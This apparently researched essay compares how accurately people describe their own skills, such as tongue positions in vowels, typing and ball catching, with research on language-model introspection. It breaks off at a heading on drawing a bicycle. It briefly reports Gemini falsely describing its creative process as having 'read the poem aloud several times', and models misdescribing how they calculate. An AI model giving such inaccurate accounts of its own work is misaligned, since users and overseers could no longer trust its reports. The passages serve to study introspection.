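# How accurately people describe their own skills, and what that implies for judging AI introspection

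## What a report about a skill is, and how its accuracy is judged

People do many things well that they describe badly or not at all, such as speaking, typing, catching a ball and recognising a face. Phoneticians, psychologists and philosophers have studied how far people can explain these abilities. Such an explanation is a self-report, a statement by a person or an AI system about its own states, reasons or way of doing something. Researchers now ask similar questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have taken methods and warnings from the human studies.

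People can say the word "cat" without knowing what their tongue does. *Describing consonants*, part of an open linguistics textbook from eCampusOntario, explains that the back of the tongue rises to the velum (the soft rear part of the roof of the mouth) for the k sound, and the tip meets the alveolar ridge (the firm gum just behind the upper teeth) for the t. A vowel chart from Cambridge University Press places the vowel between them low and at the front of the mouth. Speakers never directly see the main part of their own tongue, according to *The Lowdown on the Science of Speech Sounds* (2013), an introductory phonetics chapter, and scientists use ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging to find out what it does.

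A similar puzzle arises when a user asks a language model how it added two numbers. The model may describe the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. But models can fail to correctly describe the mechanisms they use to calculate, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. So a fluent reply is weak evidence that the model drew on anything that happened during the calculation, rather than only on what it had learned about addition in general.

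### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle supplied the usual terms for this gap, "knowing that" and "knowing how", in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, while knowing how is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim or play the piano. Ryle was attacking the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that a practical activity deserves to be called "intelligent" only because an inner act of grasping truths accompanies it.

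The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Ryle's best-known argument, which is a regress. It starts by assuming that nobody can act intelligently without first considering a true proposition about how to act. But considering a proposition is itself an act, which a person can do cleverly or stupidly. Doing it cleverly would require considering a further proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle added that knowing facts would not be enough, since a stupid player doesn't become clever just by hearing a list of truths.

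Intellectualists have answers. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know this opens the door, without putting the thought into words. In reply to the objection about the list of truths, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that a swimmer knows a fact about how to swim, but knows it in a practical way that a spectator does not. Critics find this practical way of knowing obscure, and the dispute is unresolved.

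Researchers can study self-reports without settling whether skill is a kind of factual knowledge. Some of Ryle's successors argue that it is not, because people can put their factual knowledge into words, while skilled people often cannot explain what they do. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this confuses knowing how to perform a task with knowing how to explain the performance. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his way of fighting left-handers and say that this is how he does it. A researcher who accepted only verbal descriptions would score him at zero, but one who let him choose the right film clip out of several might not. It therefore makes sense to define explicit knowledge broadly, as whatever a person can state or pick out when asked, and a procedural skill as an ability that shows in performance, whether or not the person can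 describe it.

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell, which is the most quoted remark on this subject. Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes things we know but cannot tell, and gives the example of cyclists, who may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an "entirely wrong" one, and still ride. On Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the result, and knows the acts only through the result. Motion studies can identify some of those acts afterwards, so researchers can measure the gap between what people do and what they can tell.

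People may be unable to describe a skill for different reasons. Polanyi gives the example of a downhill skier who vividly feels himself steering his whole body but could not state the principles that keep him upright. Ralph Hefferline and colleagues found that a person can learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The experimenters had to amplify the muscle's electrical signal a million times to observe it. Unlike the skier, Hefferline's subjects did not feel what they were doing, so more careful questioning would not have helped them describe it.

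### Levels at which a report can be right or wrong

A description of a skill may cover its goal, the strategy for reaching it, the cues performers use and how heavily they weigh each one, the movements, or the underlying mechanism. The mechanism is nerve and muscle in a person and the arithmetic inside the network in a language model.

A report can be accurate at one of these levels and incomplete at another, as when a cyclist describes turning left. A typical rider will say that she wants to go left, leans into the turn, and turns the handlebar to the left. She is right about the goal and the leaning, but she leaves out the first movement, which is to steer slightly to the right. This moves the wheels out from under her, so the bicycle tips to the left, and the handlebar then turns left to hold the curve. Wilbur Wright asked dozens of riders about this and never found one who stated all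 the facts correctly at first. Some agreed about the movement to the right when he questioned them further, so their reports depended partly on how they were questioned.

People misidentify the cues they use just as easily. Ball players believe they watch the ball the whole time, but their eyes jump ahead of it during its flight. Philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy use this example against the idea that knowing how requires correct belief. Intellectualists reply that the player still correctly believes that her way of tracking the ball has a chance of working. In an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary that Polanyi cites, people came to expect an electric shock when they saw certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong ones when the experimenters questioned them.

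A neural network can give the right answer for a reason people wouldn't expect. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses using a watermark that appeared in every horse picture in its training set. If the classifier had been able to explain itself and had said it recognised a horse by its mane, the explanation would have been wrong even though the label was right.

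An experimenter therefore has to choose the level of description before scoring a report. We accept "I leaned" from a cyclist without expecting her to mention her motor neurons, so it would be odd to require a model to list its internal numbers.

### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

Accuracy is how closely a self-report matches the ground truth, an independent record of what actually happened. Some AI papers call this faithfulness. The textbook account of how people say "cat" can't serve as that record because speakers differ. According to eCampusOntario, many English speakers make the t sound with the tip of the tongue, but others use the blade, just behind the tip, and some touch the upper teeth instead of the ridge behind them. Only a recording of a particular speaker can show whether that speaker's description is right.

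A student who has memorised the textbook might recite that the tip of her tongue touched the ridge. If she did use the tip, her report is accurate, but it isn't grounded, because she would have said the same thing if she had used the blade. A grounded self-report depends causally on the state or process it describes. If the internal state were different, Lindsey writes, "the description would change accordingly". Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", the transformer being the standard network design. The description is true, but the model can produce it from its training without inspecting its own architecture. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate, like the reading on a bathroom scale that responds to your weight but reads two kilos heavy.

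Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included having "read the poem aloud several times", which the model could not do. They attributed this to imitation of the human accounts of writing in its training data.

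Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere, plausible but false account of one's own state or reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give such accounts when they explain their behaviour. Confabulation differs from lying because it is sincere. Sincerity is hard to establish in a language model, and when applied to one, the term usually implies only that there is no sign of an intent to deceive.

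Privileged access is access to information about oneself that an otherwise equally informed outsider does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. Researchers test for privileged access with an observer control, in which outsiders answer the same questions about the subject. If the outsiders do equally well, the subject's answers are not evidence of privileged access.

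A report can pass the causal test and fail this one. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affects the text the model uses to make its estimate. But anyone else can read that text too. Song and colleagues found that a different model, given the same prompt and output, inferred the temperature just as accurately. *In-Context Neurofeedback* treats this result as showing reliance on surface cues. An older disagreement about people underlies this one. It concerns whether a mind has direct access to its own states, as the traditional view holds, or whether people work out their own states much as they work out other people's. For models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged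 access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense requires one process in a system to represent another as a state of that system. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside a network exceed some threshold. Its reports could be reliable and caused by what they describe, but the rule would no more monitor itself than a smoke alarm does. Lindsey adopts a similar criterion and concedes that the experiments on Claude offer only indirect evidence that Claude meets it. How much the criterion matters depends on the purpose. For someone who only wants to know whether to believe a report, a reliable rule could be enough.

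### What researchers can observe inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. In Budding's example, a model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" should rate "Paris" as the most likely continuation. The network first converts the text into lists of numbers. Each layer in a stack then transforms these numbers, using information from earlier words. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called its activations, and one run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. A long answer takes many forward passes, because the network runs again after each new token is added to the text.

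Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It serves as scratch paper, because later forward passes take it as input. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have begun to test whether it also serves as a self-report. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the computation inside a single forward pass is not written down, so the text may omit something that shaped the answer.

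A model runs on a computer, so a researcher with access to it can save its activations, run the same input again and change one thing. Nobody can do that with a person, because brain scanners and electrodes record only a fraction of brain activity, and someone who says "cat" twice is not in the same state the second time. With a model, an experimenter can test grounding almost as it is defined. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted the activations recorded on a control prompt, and added the difference back in while asking the model about its "thoughts". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a task in which the experimenters alter hidden states while the visible text stays fixed, so the text doesn't reveal the answer, and someone relying on memorised knowledge, like the phonetics student, would fail.

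Researchers can have a network's internal numbers without understanding how it works. As Budding points out, a network that sorts cats from dogs may go by pointed ears or by slit pupils, and its correct answers fit either rule. Interventions help to narrow down the explanation. In one experiment Budding discusses, Meng and colleagues changed a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then wrote of passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Such work still takes far more interpretation than reading the position of a tongue off an X-ray. Access to models' internals also varies. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same model because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to it, so they used four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download.

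### Two uses of a human baseline

Comparisons between models and people can be used as description or as a standard, and the two uses need different arguments. Used as description, evidence about people shows what a capable mind can and cannot report. A speaker can be wrong about where her tongue goes when she talks and still be fluent. Similarly, if a model describes incorrectly how it adds, the error does not show that it cannot add or that it is hiding something.

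Using human performance as a standard means requiring a model to match it before anyone relies on the model's explanations. Findings about how accurately people describe their own skills give no reason to set the standard there. How much error is tolerable depends on what the report is for, even when the report comes from a person. A cyclist's wrong idea about how her handlebar works does little harm on an ordinary ride. A motorcyclist who has to swerve around a car needs the correct idea, which is why riding schools teach it. A bank that asks a model why it turned down a loan applicant likewise needs an accurate answer, even though loan officers also get their own reasons wrong.

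## Speakers' descriptions of their tongues, checked against X-rays

For more than thirty years, phoneticians described the position of the tongue in vowels without any good way of seeing it. Alexander Melville Bell, a Scottish teacher of elocution, published the founding system in 1867. It classified each vowel by how high the raised part of the tongue was and whether it was towards the front, centre or back of the mouth. The vowel of "beat" was high and front, and the vowel of "boot" high and back. Henry Sweet and most other phoneticians adopted the system with changes. *The Weaknesses of the Tongue-Arching Model of Vowel Articulation* (Wood, 1975) reports that Daniel Jones compared it to latitude and longitude. Modern vowel charts, including those that put the vowel of "cat" low and at the front, descend from it.

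Bell and Sweet based their descriptions largely on muscular sensation, according to J. C. Catford, a phonetician who later defended them. Their system is therefore a large collection of self-reports by trained observers. The observers did not always agree. Wood points out in *The History of the Classical Vowel Articulation Model* (1987) that Bell called the vowel of "let" low, while Sweet and two others called it mid. Bell and Sweet thought the vowel of "father" was mid, while everyone else thought it was low. The observers may just have pronounced these words differently, and someone had to look inside a mouth to find out whose description was right.

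### Foil strips and X-ray pictures

In 1910, E. A. Meyer recorded the outline of speakers' tongues by hanging fine strips of metal foil from a false palate, which the tongue bent as it moved. Speakers of German, Dutch and Swedish held the tongue lower in a vowel like that of "bit" than in one like that of "bait". Bell's system had the reverse order, classing the vowel of "bit" as high and that of "bait" as mid.

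Phoneticians were slow to act on this. Wilhelm Viëtor agreed that earlier ideas about the tongue had been largely wrong and announced that he would revise his popular textbooks, but never did. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen reported Meyer's results in his handbook but kept the old system. He gave great weight to the agreement among many observers' subjective judgments, which rested on a very large number of observations. That is a reasonable argument if the observers' mistakes are independent, but phoneticians who had all learned the same system could easily share the same mistake. Jespersen had some excuse for waiting, since the Czech phonetician Josef Chlumský had tried the foil method and could not get good results.

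G. Oscar Russell, at Ohio State University, took his first X-rays to show his students the system at work, but he could not get a convincing set of pictures. After taking several thousand X-rays of more than 400 people, he decided that the system was false.

Sidney Wood, of Lund University, later gathered 38 sets of X-ray tracings, covering 15 languages, that other researchers had published over about half a century. Those researchers had been working on subjects ranging from language teaching to speech therapy, so they had not picked their speakers to prove Bell wrong. Wood enlarged the tracings to natural size and compared tongue height in pairs of vowels. The English words below are only a rough guide to the sounds, because most of the speakers were using other languages.

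| Vowels compared | Higher tongue according to the system | X-ray sets that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| "bit" and "bait" | "bit" | 0 of 7 |
| "put" and "boat" | "put" | 3 of 7 |
| "boat" and "father" | "boat" | about two thirds |
| "bought" and "father" | "bought" | about one third of 22 |

The order of tongue height for "bought" and "father" looks random. The tongue was clearly higher for "bought" in about a third of the sets, lower in six and roughly level in the rest. Jespersen had found these back vowels especially hard to place. For "bit", however, the seven sets agree with one another and contradict the system. Critics suspected that early X-rays had distorted speech because their slow exposures forced speakers to hold or repeat a vowel. But in 1972 Peter Ladefoged and colleagues used X-ray film and found the same reversal in five of six American speakers.

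Wood's explanation is that the tongue can rise in two ways: the jaw can carry it up, or it can bunch up within the jaw. In a German speaker whose tracings he examined closely, the jaw stayed nearly closed for the "bit" vowel while the tongue lay flat. For the "bait" vowel, the jaw dropped but the tongue stayed bunched and ended up higher than for "bit". Someone who noticed mainly the jaw would therefore wrongly rank the "bit" vowel as higher. Nineteenth-century phoneticians may have been doing something like this, since they were still arguing late in the century about whether "height" meant the height of the tongue or of the jaw.

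### Feeling or hearing

Russell argued, less charitably, that the phoneticians had never felt their tongues at all. He thought a scholar listens to a vowel and ends up "describing in terms of a physiology he imagines". In *Synchronized X-ray, oscillograph, sound and movie experiments*, his paper to a congress in 1935, Russell pointed out that people normally learn to speak by ear. Deaf pupils, who have to learn by touch and sight, make slow progress with inaccurate results, and he took this as a sign that speakers learn little from the sensations in their tongues. Martin Joos went further in 1948, saying that phoneticians who believed they could feel their tongue positions were victims of self-deception.

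Joos's evidence was acoustic. The throat and mouth amplify some frequencies of the voice more than others, and phoneticians call the amplified frequencies formants. The first formant is higher in the vowels that phoneticians call low, and the second is lower in those they call back. Ladefoged found that traditional descriptions of vowels fit the formants considerably better than they fit the position of the tongue. Fischer-Jørgensen (1984) observes in *Some Basic Vowel Features* that Jones spaced most of his reference vowels by ear, so Ladefoged's finding is weaker evidence against Jones than against Bell.

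Listening can mislead phoneticians about the tongue's position. The second formant of the vowel in "bit" is some 300 or 400 hertz lower than that of the vowel in "beat", and phoneticians took this to mean that the tongue moves back. Wood calculated that a difference this large would require the tongue to move back by as much as two centimetres. Lowering the tongue by about three millimetres has the same effect, and the X-rays show that the tongue lowers and does not move back.

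Hearing does not fully explain the phoneticians' descriptions, though. Wood estimates that the German speaker's first formant lies between 325 and 375 hertz for the "bit" vowel and between 300 and 350 for the "bait" vowel. A phonetician going by ear alone should have put the two at about the same height, or "bit" slightly lower. Eli Fischer-Jørgensen suggests that spelling played a part, since the German "bit" vowel is spelled with the letter i, like the "beat" vowel. When she cut such vowels out of German words and played them to Danish listeners, the listeners compared them to Danish mid vowels. The phoneticians' reports were therefore probably influenced by several things, including the sound, the spelling and the neatness of the system itself.

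If Russell was even partly right, many of these descriptions were ungrounded, because they depended on the sound of the vowel and not on the position of the tongue. The sound does not determine the position, since Russell's X-rays showed a single speaker using several tongue positions for one vowel. However, X-rays show only where the tongue was, not why a phonetician described it wrongly. Someone who misjudged a real sensation would make the same kind of error as someone who had only listened.

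### The case for the phoneticians

Catford and Fischer-Jørgensen both thought that the critics exaggerated. Catford thought there was "obviously a close correlation" between felt and actual positions, and that nobody should expect the two to be identical. Fischer-Jørgensen pointed to X-rays that agree well with the traditional account, including those of five American speakers whom Mona Lindau studied in 1978. She also doubted some of the critics' evidence. One of Ladefoged's worst examples came from 1929 X-rays of Stephen Jones, who spoke with one chain along his tongue and another through his nose. Fischer-Jørgensen had heard that he'd also had all the teeth on one side pulled to get better pictures, and she wrote that this hardly made his pronunciation more natural. Wood's survey does not include those pictures.

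She argued mainly that the critics had misread the system. They treated height as the absolute position of the tongue's highest point, an idea that came largely from Daniel Jones. She took it as the relative distance between tongue and palate, to be compared only among vowels of the same family. On this view, the vowel of "bit" is the highest in a family of lax vowels, which speakers make with a flatter tongue. It doesn't matter whether it is above or below the vowel of "bait", which is tense. The vowels of "bought" and "father" belong to separate families, because speakers round their lips for the first but not the second. This reading removes most of the contradictions. She conceded that the system had neglected the throat, where the passage is narrowest in vowels such as that of "father".

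Wood replied that any survey of living things will include individuals who fit a wrong theory. He granted that a few misjudged vowels would be easy to move, but he objected to the system, which predicted tongue positions from a mistaken theory of how the mouth produces vowel sounds.

Both sides can be right, because they are arguing about how to classify vowels, and relative height within a family may work well for that. But Fischer-Jørgensen's repair considerably weakens the case that people can feel where their tongues are. Under it, we can credit the phoneticians with knowing that "beat" has a higher tongue than "bait", and "bit" a higher one than "bet", but not with knowing where the tongue is in "bit" compared with "bait". Bell's system appeared to offer that comparison, and Jespersen thought many observers had confirmed it.

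### A vowel on request

Another finding in Russell's congress paper matters to anyone who questions people about a skill. He had built equipment that took a single X-ray, lasting 1/120 of a second, at a chosen point in a chosen vowel while the speaker was talking. It also recorded the sound and filmed the speaker's face. He could then compare a vowel in conversation with the same vowel spoken on request.

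Russell X-rayed the vowel of "cock" as an American from the Midwest said "don't cock that gun, it might go off". He also told the speaker to open the mouth and prolong the same vowel until he said to stop. The two vowels sounded identical to a listener, but the tongue positions were entirely different. Russell got a similar result for the lips when he asked for a long "oo", as in "pooh", spoken "in your normal natural way". The speaker puckered in a way that did not appear in ordinary talk, so the instruction to open the mouth may not fully explain the first result. Russell's pictures come from very few people, so they show that this can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

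Suppose a researcher asks a woman where her tongue goes when she says "ah". She says "ah", pays attention, and reports that her tongue lies low in her mouth. Her report may be true of the "ah" she has just produced but false of the vowel she uses in normal speech. The researcher could then score her as right or wrong depending on whether the X-ray shows the requested vowel or her normal speech. Those scores would measure different things, so the researcher should compare her report with a recording of the utterance it describes. To test whether she knows how she normally talks, the researcher has to record her talking normally, and she has to answer from memory.

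### People without phonetic training

Phoneticians might be unusually bad at describing their own tongues because they had a theory to defend. Ordinary speakers have no such theory, but they have also had little practice. In *Tactile awareness in children and adults during the production of isolated syllables* (2001), Lohman and colleagues tested 90 people in three groups, with average ages of about 7, 11 and 19. Each person imitated a syllable made of a consonant and a neutral vowel, and described where the tongue had been. They then used a line drawing of the mouth to help them answer multiple-choice questions about how high and how far forward the tongue was, and whether it touched the teeth or anything else. Everyone could give some description, and total scores rose with age.

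Consonants such as t and k are easier to describe than vowels, because the tongue presses against something. Later researchers built a test that also covers vowels, called a phonetic or articulatory awareness task. In the first part, a person says a consonant three times and decides whether the front or the back of the tongue made it. In the other three parts, the person alternates between two vowels, such as "ee" and "oo", and says which has the tongue further back, higher or lower. Guessing would get about half the answers right.

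Ayala, Eads and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and Somatosensory Development for Speech in Later Childhood*, gave the task to 98 children aged 9 to 15 to get reference scores for speech clinics. The median child got 78% right on consonants, 75% on each of the two questions about vowel height, and only 56% on which vowel was further back. Older children scored slightly higher overall, but the link with age was not statistically significant.

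The children seemed to feel vowel height nearly as well as they could place a consonant, despite the phoneticians' failures. Two features of the test make this less surprising. Ayala and colleagues left out pairs of vowels that sound alike, so the children were comparing vowels that lie well apart, whereas the phoneticians went wrong over close neighbours. The researchers also took the correct answers from the typical formants of American vowels, without imaging any tongues. The children could hear themselves speak, so they could have done well by judging height from the sound, as Russell accused the phoneticians of doing. The two height questions asked the same thing in opposite ways, yet children who did well on one did only moderately better on the other.

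Some evidence suggests that the answers draw on a real sense of the tongue's position. The children also said vowels while holding a tongue depressor between their teeth, with noise in their ears to stop them hearing themselves. Those who kept their vowels closest to normal tended to score higher on the awareness questions. The correlation was weak, about 0.28, and Ayala and colleagues warn that the ability to concentrate could account for some of the links between their tests. An earlier pilot with 18 women found no such correlation.

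Adults do not seem to do much better than these children. In *Sensory acuity and cross-language phonetic similarity jointly predict second language vowel production* (Li, McAllister and colleagues, 2026), forty English-speaking adults who had started learning Mandarin after childhood, none with phonetic training, averaged 72.5% on the task, with individual scores from 41% to 94%. If people do improve with age, as the 2001 study found, most of the improvement on questions like these may come before age nine or ten.

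Li and colleagues recorded those adults saying two Mandarin vowels, one close to English "oo" and one that English lacks, which resembles the vowel in French "tu". People who scored higher on the awareness task came closer to native speakers on the unfamiliar vowel, but not on the familiar one. Their ability to hear fine differences between vowels didn't predict how well they said either. Perhaps people who can tell where their tongue is find it easier to move it to a new position. But the finding needs repeating before anyone relies much on it, because the researchers tested eight possible predictors for each vowel, and a separate test of tongue placement, in which noise masked the speakers' voices, didn't predict performance on either vowel.

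### What the tongue can tell its owner

*Somatosensory categorization of vowels* describes an experiment that tested whether people can identify vowels without hearing them. Sensors tracked each participant's tongue, and a visual display guided it into postures within the range of three vowels, roughly those of "bait", "bet" and "bat". The participants followed the display without trying to speak. They then whispered while white noise played in their ears, and chose which of the three vowels the posture belonged to. They could identify vowels this way, which is not what Joos's talk of self-deception would suggest. The three vowels differ mainly in height, so people evidently get some information about vowel height from the tongue.

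However, the participants only had to recognise a posture as belonging to a familiar vowel. Bell and Sweet had to say where the tongue was, and the children had to compare two positions in space. Much like Stanley's boxer, a person may know the feel of a vowel well enough to name it but be unable to say whether the tongue is higher or further back.

Touch probably accounts for much of what speakers get right. When the tongue tip meets the ridge behind the teeth for t, receptors in the skin register where it makes contact. People can therefore usually say that t involves the front of the tongue and k the back. In most vowels the tongue touches little, so speakers have to rely more on the sense of position from muscles and stretched skin. They can still rank vowels that are far apart in height, perhaps with help from the jaw and the ear. But they are bad at saying which of two vowels is further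 back, and even professionals ranked neighbouring vowels wrongly.

Speakers then use hearing to fill in what they can't feel, and they may not notice they are doing so. Feeling and hearing are hard to separate even for a listener. *Auditory and Somatosensory Interaction in Speech Perception in Children and Adults* describes work by Ito and colleagues in which people heard sounds between "head" and "had" while a device moved the skin of their faces. They heard "head" more often when the movement matched the way a speaker forms its vowel. A phonetician who repeats a vowel aloud to find out where her tongue is also hears the vowel, and she can't easily tell how much of her answer came from feeling her tongue.

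## Tests of what skilled performers know about their own movements

It is much easier to check what people know about their finger movements than about their tongue movements. Every key has a fixed place and a computer can record each keystroke, so researchers can tell where a typist's finger went without an X-ray. Psychologists have compared what people do when typing, catching or using other everyday skills with what they can say about it.

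### Typists and the blank keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested how well people know the layout of the standard English keyboard. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'*, 100 students and local residents took a short typing test, averaging 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard, and on average they placed only about 15 of the 26 correctly.

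The typists put 57% of the letters in the right place and 22.3%, or about six letters, in the wrong place, and left out the rest, according to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013). Some of the correct answers may not have come from typing, because anyone who knows the name QWERTY can fill in six keys without ever having used a keyboard.

Typists did better when prompted for particular keys, getting 79% right. Snyder and colleagues also used a recognition test, and concluded from all three methods that typists' explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and inaccurate.

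Liu, Crump and Logan had found something similar in 2010, when they asked typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. One group imagined the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. Those who only imagined it were slower and made larger errors than the other two groups. The typists who typed the letters could presumably work out the direction from the movement they had just made. If so, they learned where the keys were partly by observing themselves, and someone watching their hands could have done the same.

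### Words and keystrokes

Gordon Logan, who supervised Snyder's study, and Matthew Crump explain these results by dividing the control of typing into two levels, which they call loops. Yamaguchi and Logan (2014), in *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, describe how the loops work together. The outer loop breaks a sentence into words and passes them to the inner loop one at a time. The inner loop activates all the keystrokes for a word at once and carries them out in the right order. The outer loop detects errors from what appears on the screen, while the inner loop detects them from the feel of the keys. Because the outer loop handles only words, it does not need to store the positions of the keys. A typist asked where the letter B is must therefore answer using the outer loop, which may never have had that information.

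In 2009 Logan and Crump asked typists to type only the letters in each word that belong to one hand. The typists slowed down and made many more errors. This disruption did not occur when the experimenters marked the same letters with colour. The typists evidently had trouble keeping track of which hand types which letter, as one would expect if the outer loop does not normally monitor the hands.

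Yamaguchi and Logan also tested the division by making skilled typists type like beginners, who read a letter, look for its key and press it, one letter at a time. Scrambling the letters of a word makes experts type in much the same way, because the letters no longer form a familiar unit. A laser keyboard, which projects an image of the keys onto a flat surface, also slows experts considerably, because they can't feel the keys. But even when the laser keyboard disrupted their individual keystrokes, they still largely handled each word as a single unit. This is good evidence for two levels of control, but less direct evidence about what typists are aware of.

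Typists control their fingers in different ways. In *What are you Looking at?*, Pinet (2024) separated touch typists from others by having people type without being able to see the keys. A typist who depends on glancing down can use the keyboard as a reminder, so her skill may not require her to store every key's position in memory.

Typists' descriptions of what they attend to partly support the two-loop account. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* (Rieger and Bart, 2016), people trained to type with ten fingers reported paying less attention to the keyboard and their fingers than people with their own typing styles. The two groups reported similar attention to touch, but the ten-finger typists said they used it more to detect errors. Rieger and Bart suggest that typists use touch largely without conscious control until something goes wrong. Their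 evidence consists of self-reports, however, and typists are not always aware of the errors they correct, according to work by Pinet and Nozari cited in *Are fluent letter dyads really fluent?*

### Did typists once know and then forget?

Psychologists have usually thought that a skill begins as conscious knowledge. A learner attends to each step, and with practice the steps become automatic and the learner forgets the details. On this view, typists once knew where every key was and have forgotten many of the positions.

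Snyder and colleagues tested whether typists' explicit knowledge of a keyboard is greatest when they start learning it and then fades. They studied 24 skilled typists who learned the Dvorak layout, which puts the letters in different places from QWERTY. After a touch-typing tutorial, the typists placed about 17 letters correctly on a blank Dvorak keyboard and did about as well on a QWERTY one. If explicit knowledge fades, they should have known the Dvorak keyboard better, because they had used it for about two hours and QWERTY for about twelve years. Logan concluded that "we don't consciously learn how to do it in the first place".

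This goes further than the evidence. Seventeen letters is a fair amount to learn in two hours, and some of that learning may well have been conscious. A single test after the tutorial would not show whether the typists had known more partway through or were still learning when it ended. They were also experienced typists, so a child who has never typed might learn differently. Logan himself recalls a typing class in which one of the first assignments was to memorise the keyboard. Still, the Dvorak result counts against the idea that every typist starts with a complete map of the keyboard and loses it. It also means that researchers can't assume a skilled person who describes a skill poorly was once able to describe it well.

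### Catching a ball

People can easily ignore the positions of keys, but they generally know whether they are looking up or down. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) used this awareness to test whether people can report the information they use to catch a ball.

Suppose someone throws a ball straight towards you and you keep your eyes on it. If it is going to land in front of you, your gaze rises and then falls. If it is going over your head, your gaze rises faster and faster. If it is going to hit you in the eye, your gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly, even while the ball is coming down, because the ball is also getting closer.

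Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball leaves the thrower's hand at your eye level with horizontal speed u and reaches you after T seconds. At time t, its height above your eye is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from you is u(T − t). The tangent of your angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance, which is gt/(2u). The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate, so the angle grows at a decreasing rate.

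Fielders seem to use the angle of their gaze to adjust how fast they run. If a fielder is running forward and her gaze starts to drop, she speeds up, because the ball is going to fall short. If her gaze starts to rise faster, she slows down. She doesn't need to predict where the ball will land, because she will meet it if she keeps her gaze rising in the right way.

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he was wrong about how catchers use that angle. The others said they relied on experience or judged by the highest point of the ball's flight. But a catcher can't see when an approaching ball reaches its highest point, and fielders start running in the right direction before it gets there.

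Next, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them to imagine watching five throws. Judges marked the students' descriptions, giving half marks to partly correct ones. The highest average score for a throw was 98%, but the average for the ball caught at eye level was only 28%. Most students wrongly thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident of this as of their correct answers, and the skilled players among them did no better than the rest.

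Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from a mistaken theory. People may picture the ball rising and falling as seen from the side, and assume that their gaze does the same. This gives the right answer for a ball that lands short but the wrong one for a ball that arrives at eye level. The correct reports would then be ungrounded, like the phonetics student's recitation about her tongue. An experimenter who tested only balls that landed short would not have discovered the mistake.

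To test whether people might know what their gaze does but be unable to recall it while sitting in a chair, the researchers had nine students catch real balls while attending to their gaze, then immediately choose from seven descriptions. Accuracy for eye-level catches was 53%, compared with 28% when the earlier group had described imagined ones, an improvement of borderline statistical significance. On the catch nearest to eye level, only one student chose the correct description. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

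The six made a small mistake, since the gaze rises slowly near the end of the flight. Reed and colleagues reply that the change should have been detectable, because fielders in an earlier experiment controlled their running by similar changes at much steeper angles. That shows that the system guiding the legs can detect the change, but not that the person can notice it. The two students who reported a drop seem more clearly wrong, but the camera recorded the line from the eye to the ball, not the direction of the eyes, so a student who glanced down at her hands would have been right to report a drop.

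People might also be guided by some other quantity that changes with the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues answer that anyone who consciously knew such a quantity could have worked out the angle from it when asked. This seems plausible for judging whether the gaze is going up or down, but less so for judging whether its rise is slowing.

A catcher also doesn't need to store the rule as a sentence. McLeod and Maass evolved a small neural network that took the changing angle as input and produced forward or backward acceleration as output. It arrived at the strategy people use, though the rule existed only in the strengths of its connections. Reed and colleagues think something similar is true of people. They add that catchers may be better off if their beliefs can't interfere, because someone who ran so that her gaze rose and then fell would never catch the ball.

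### Drawing a bicycle

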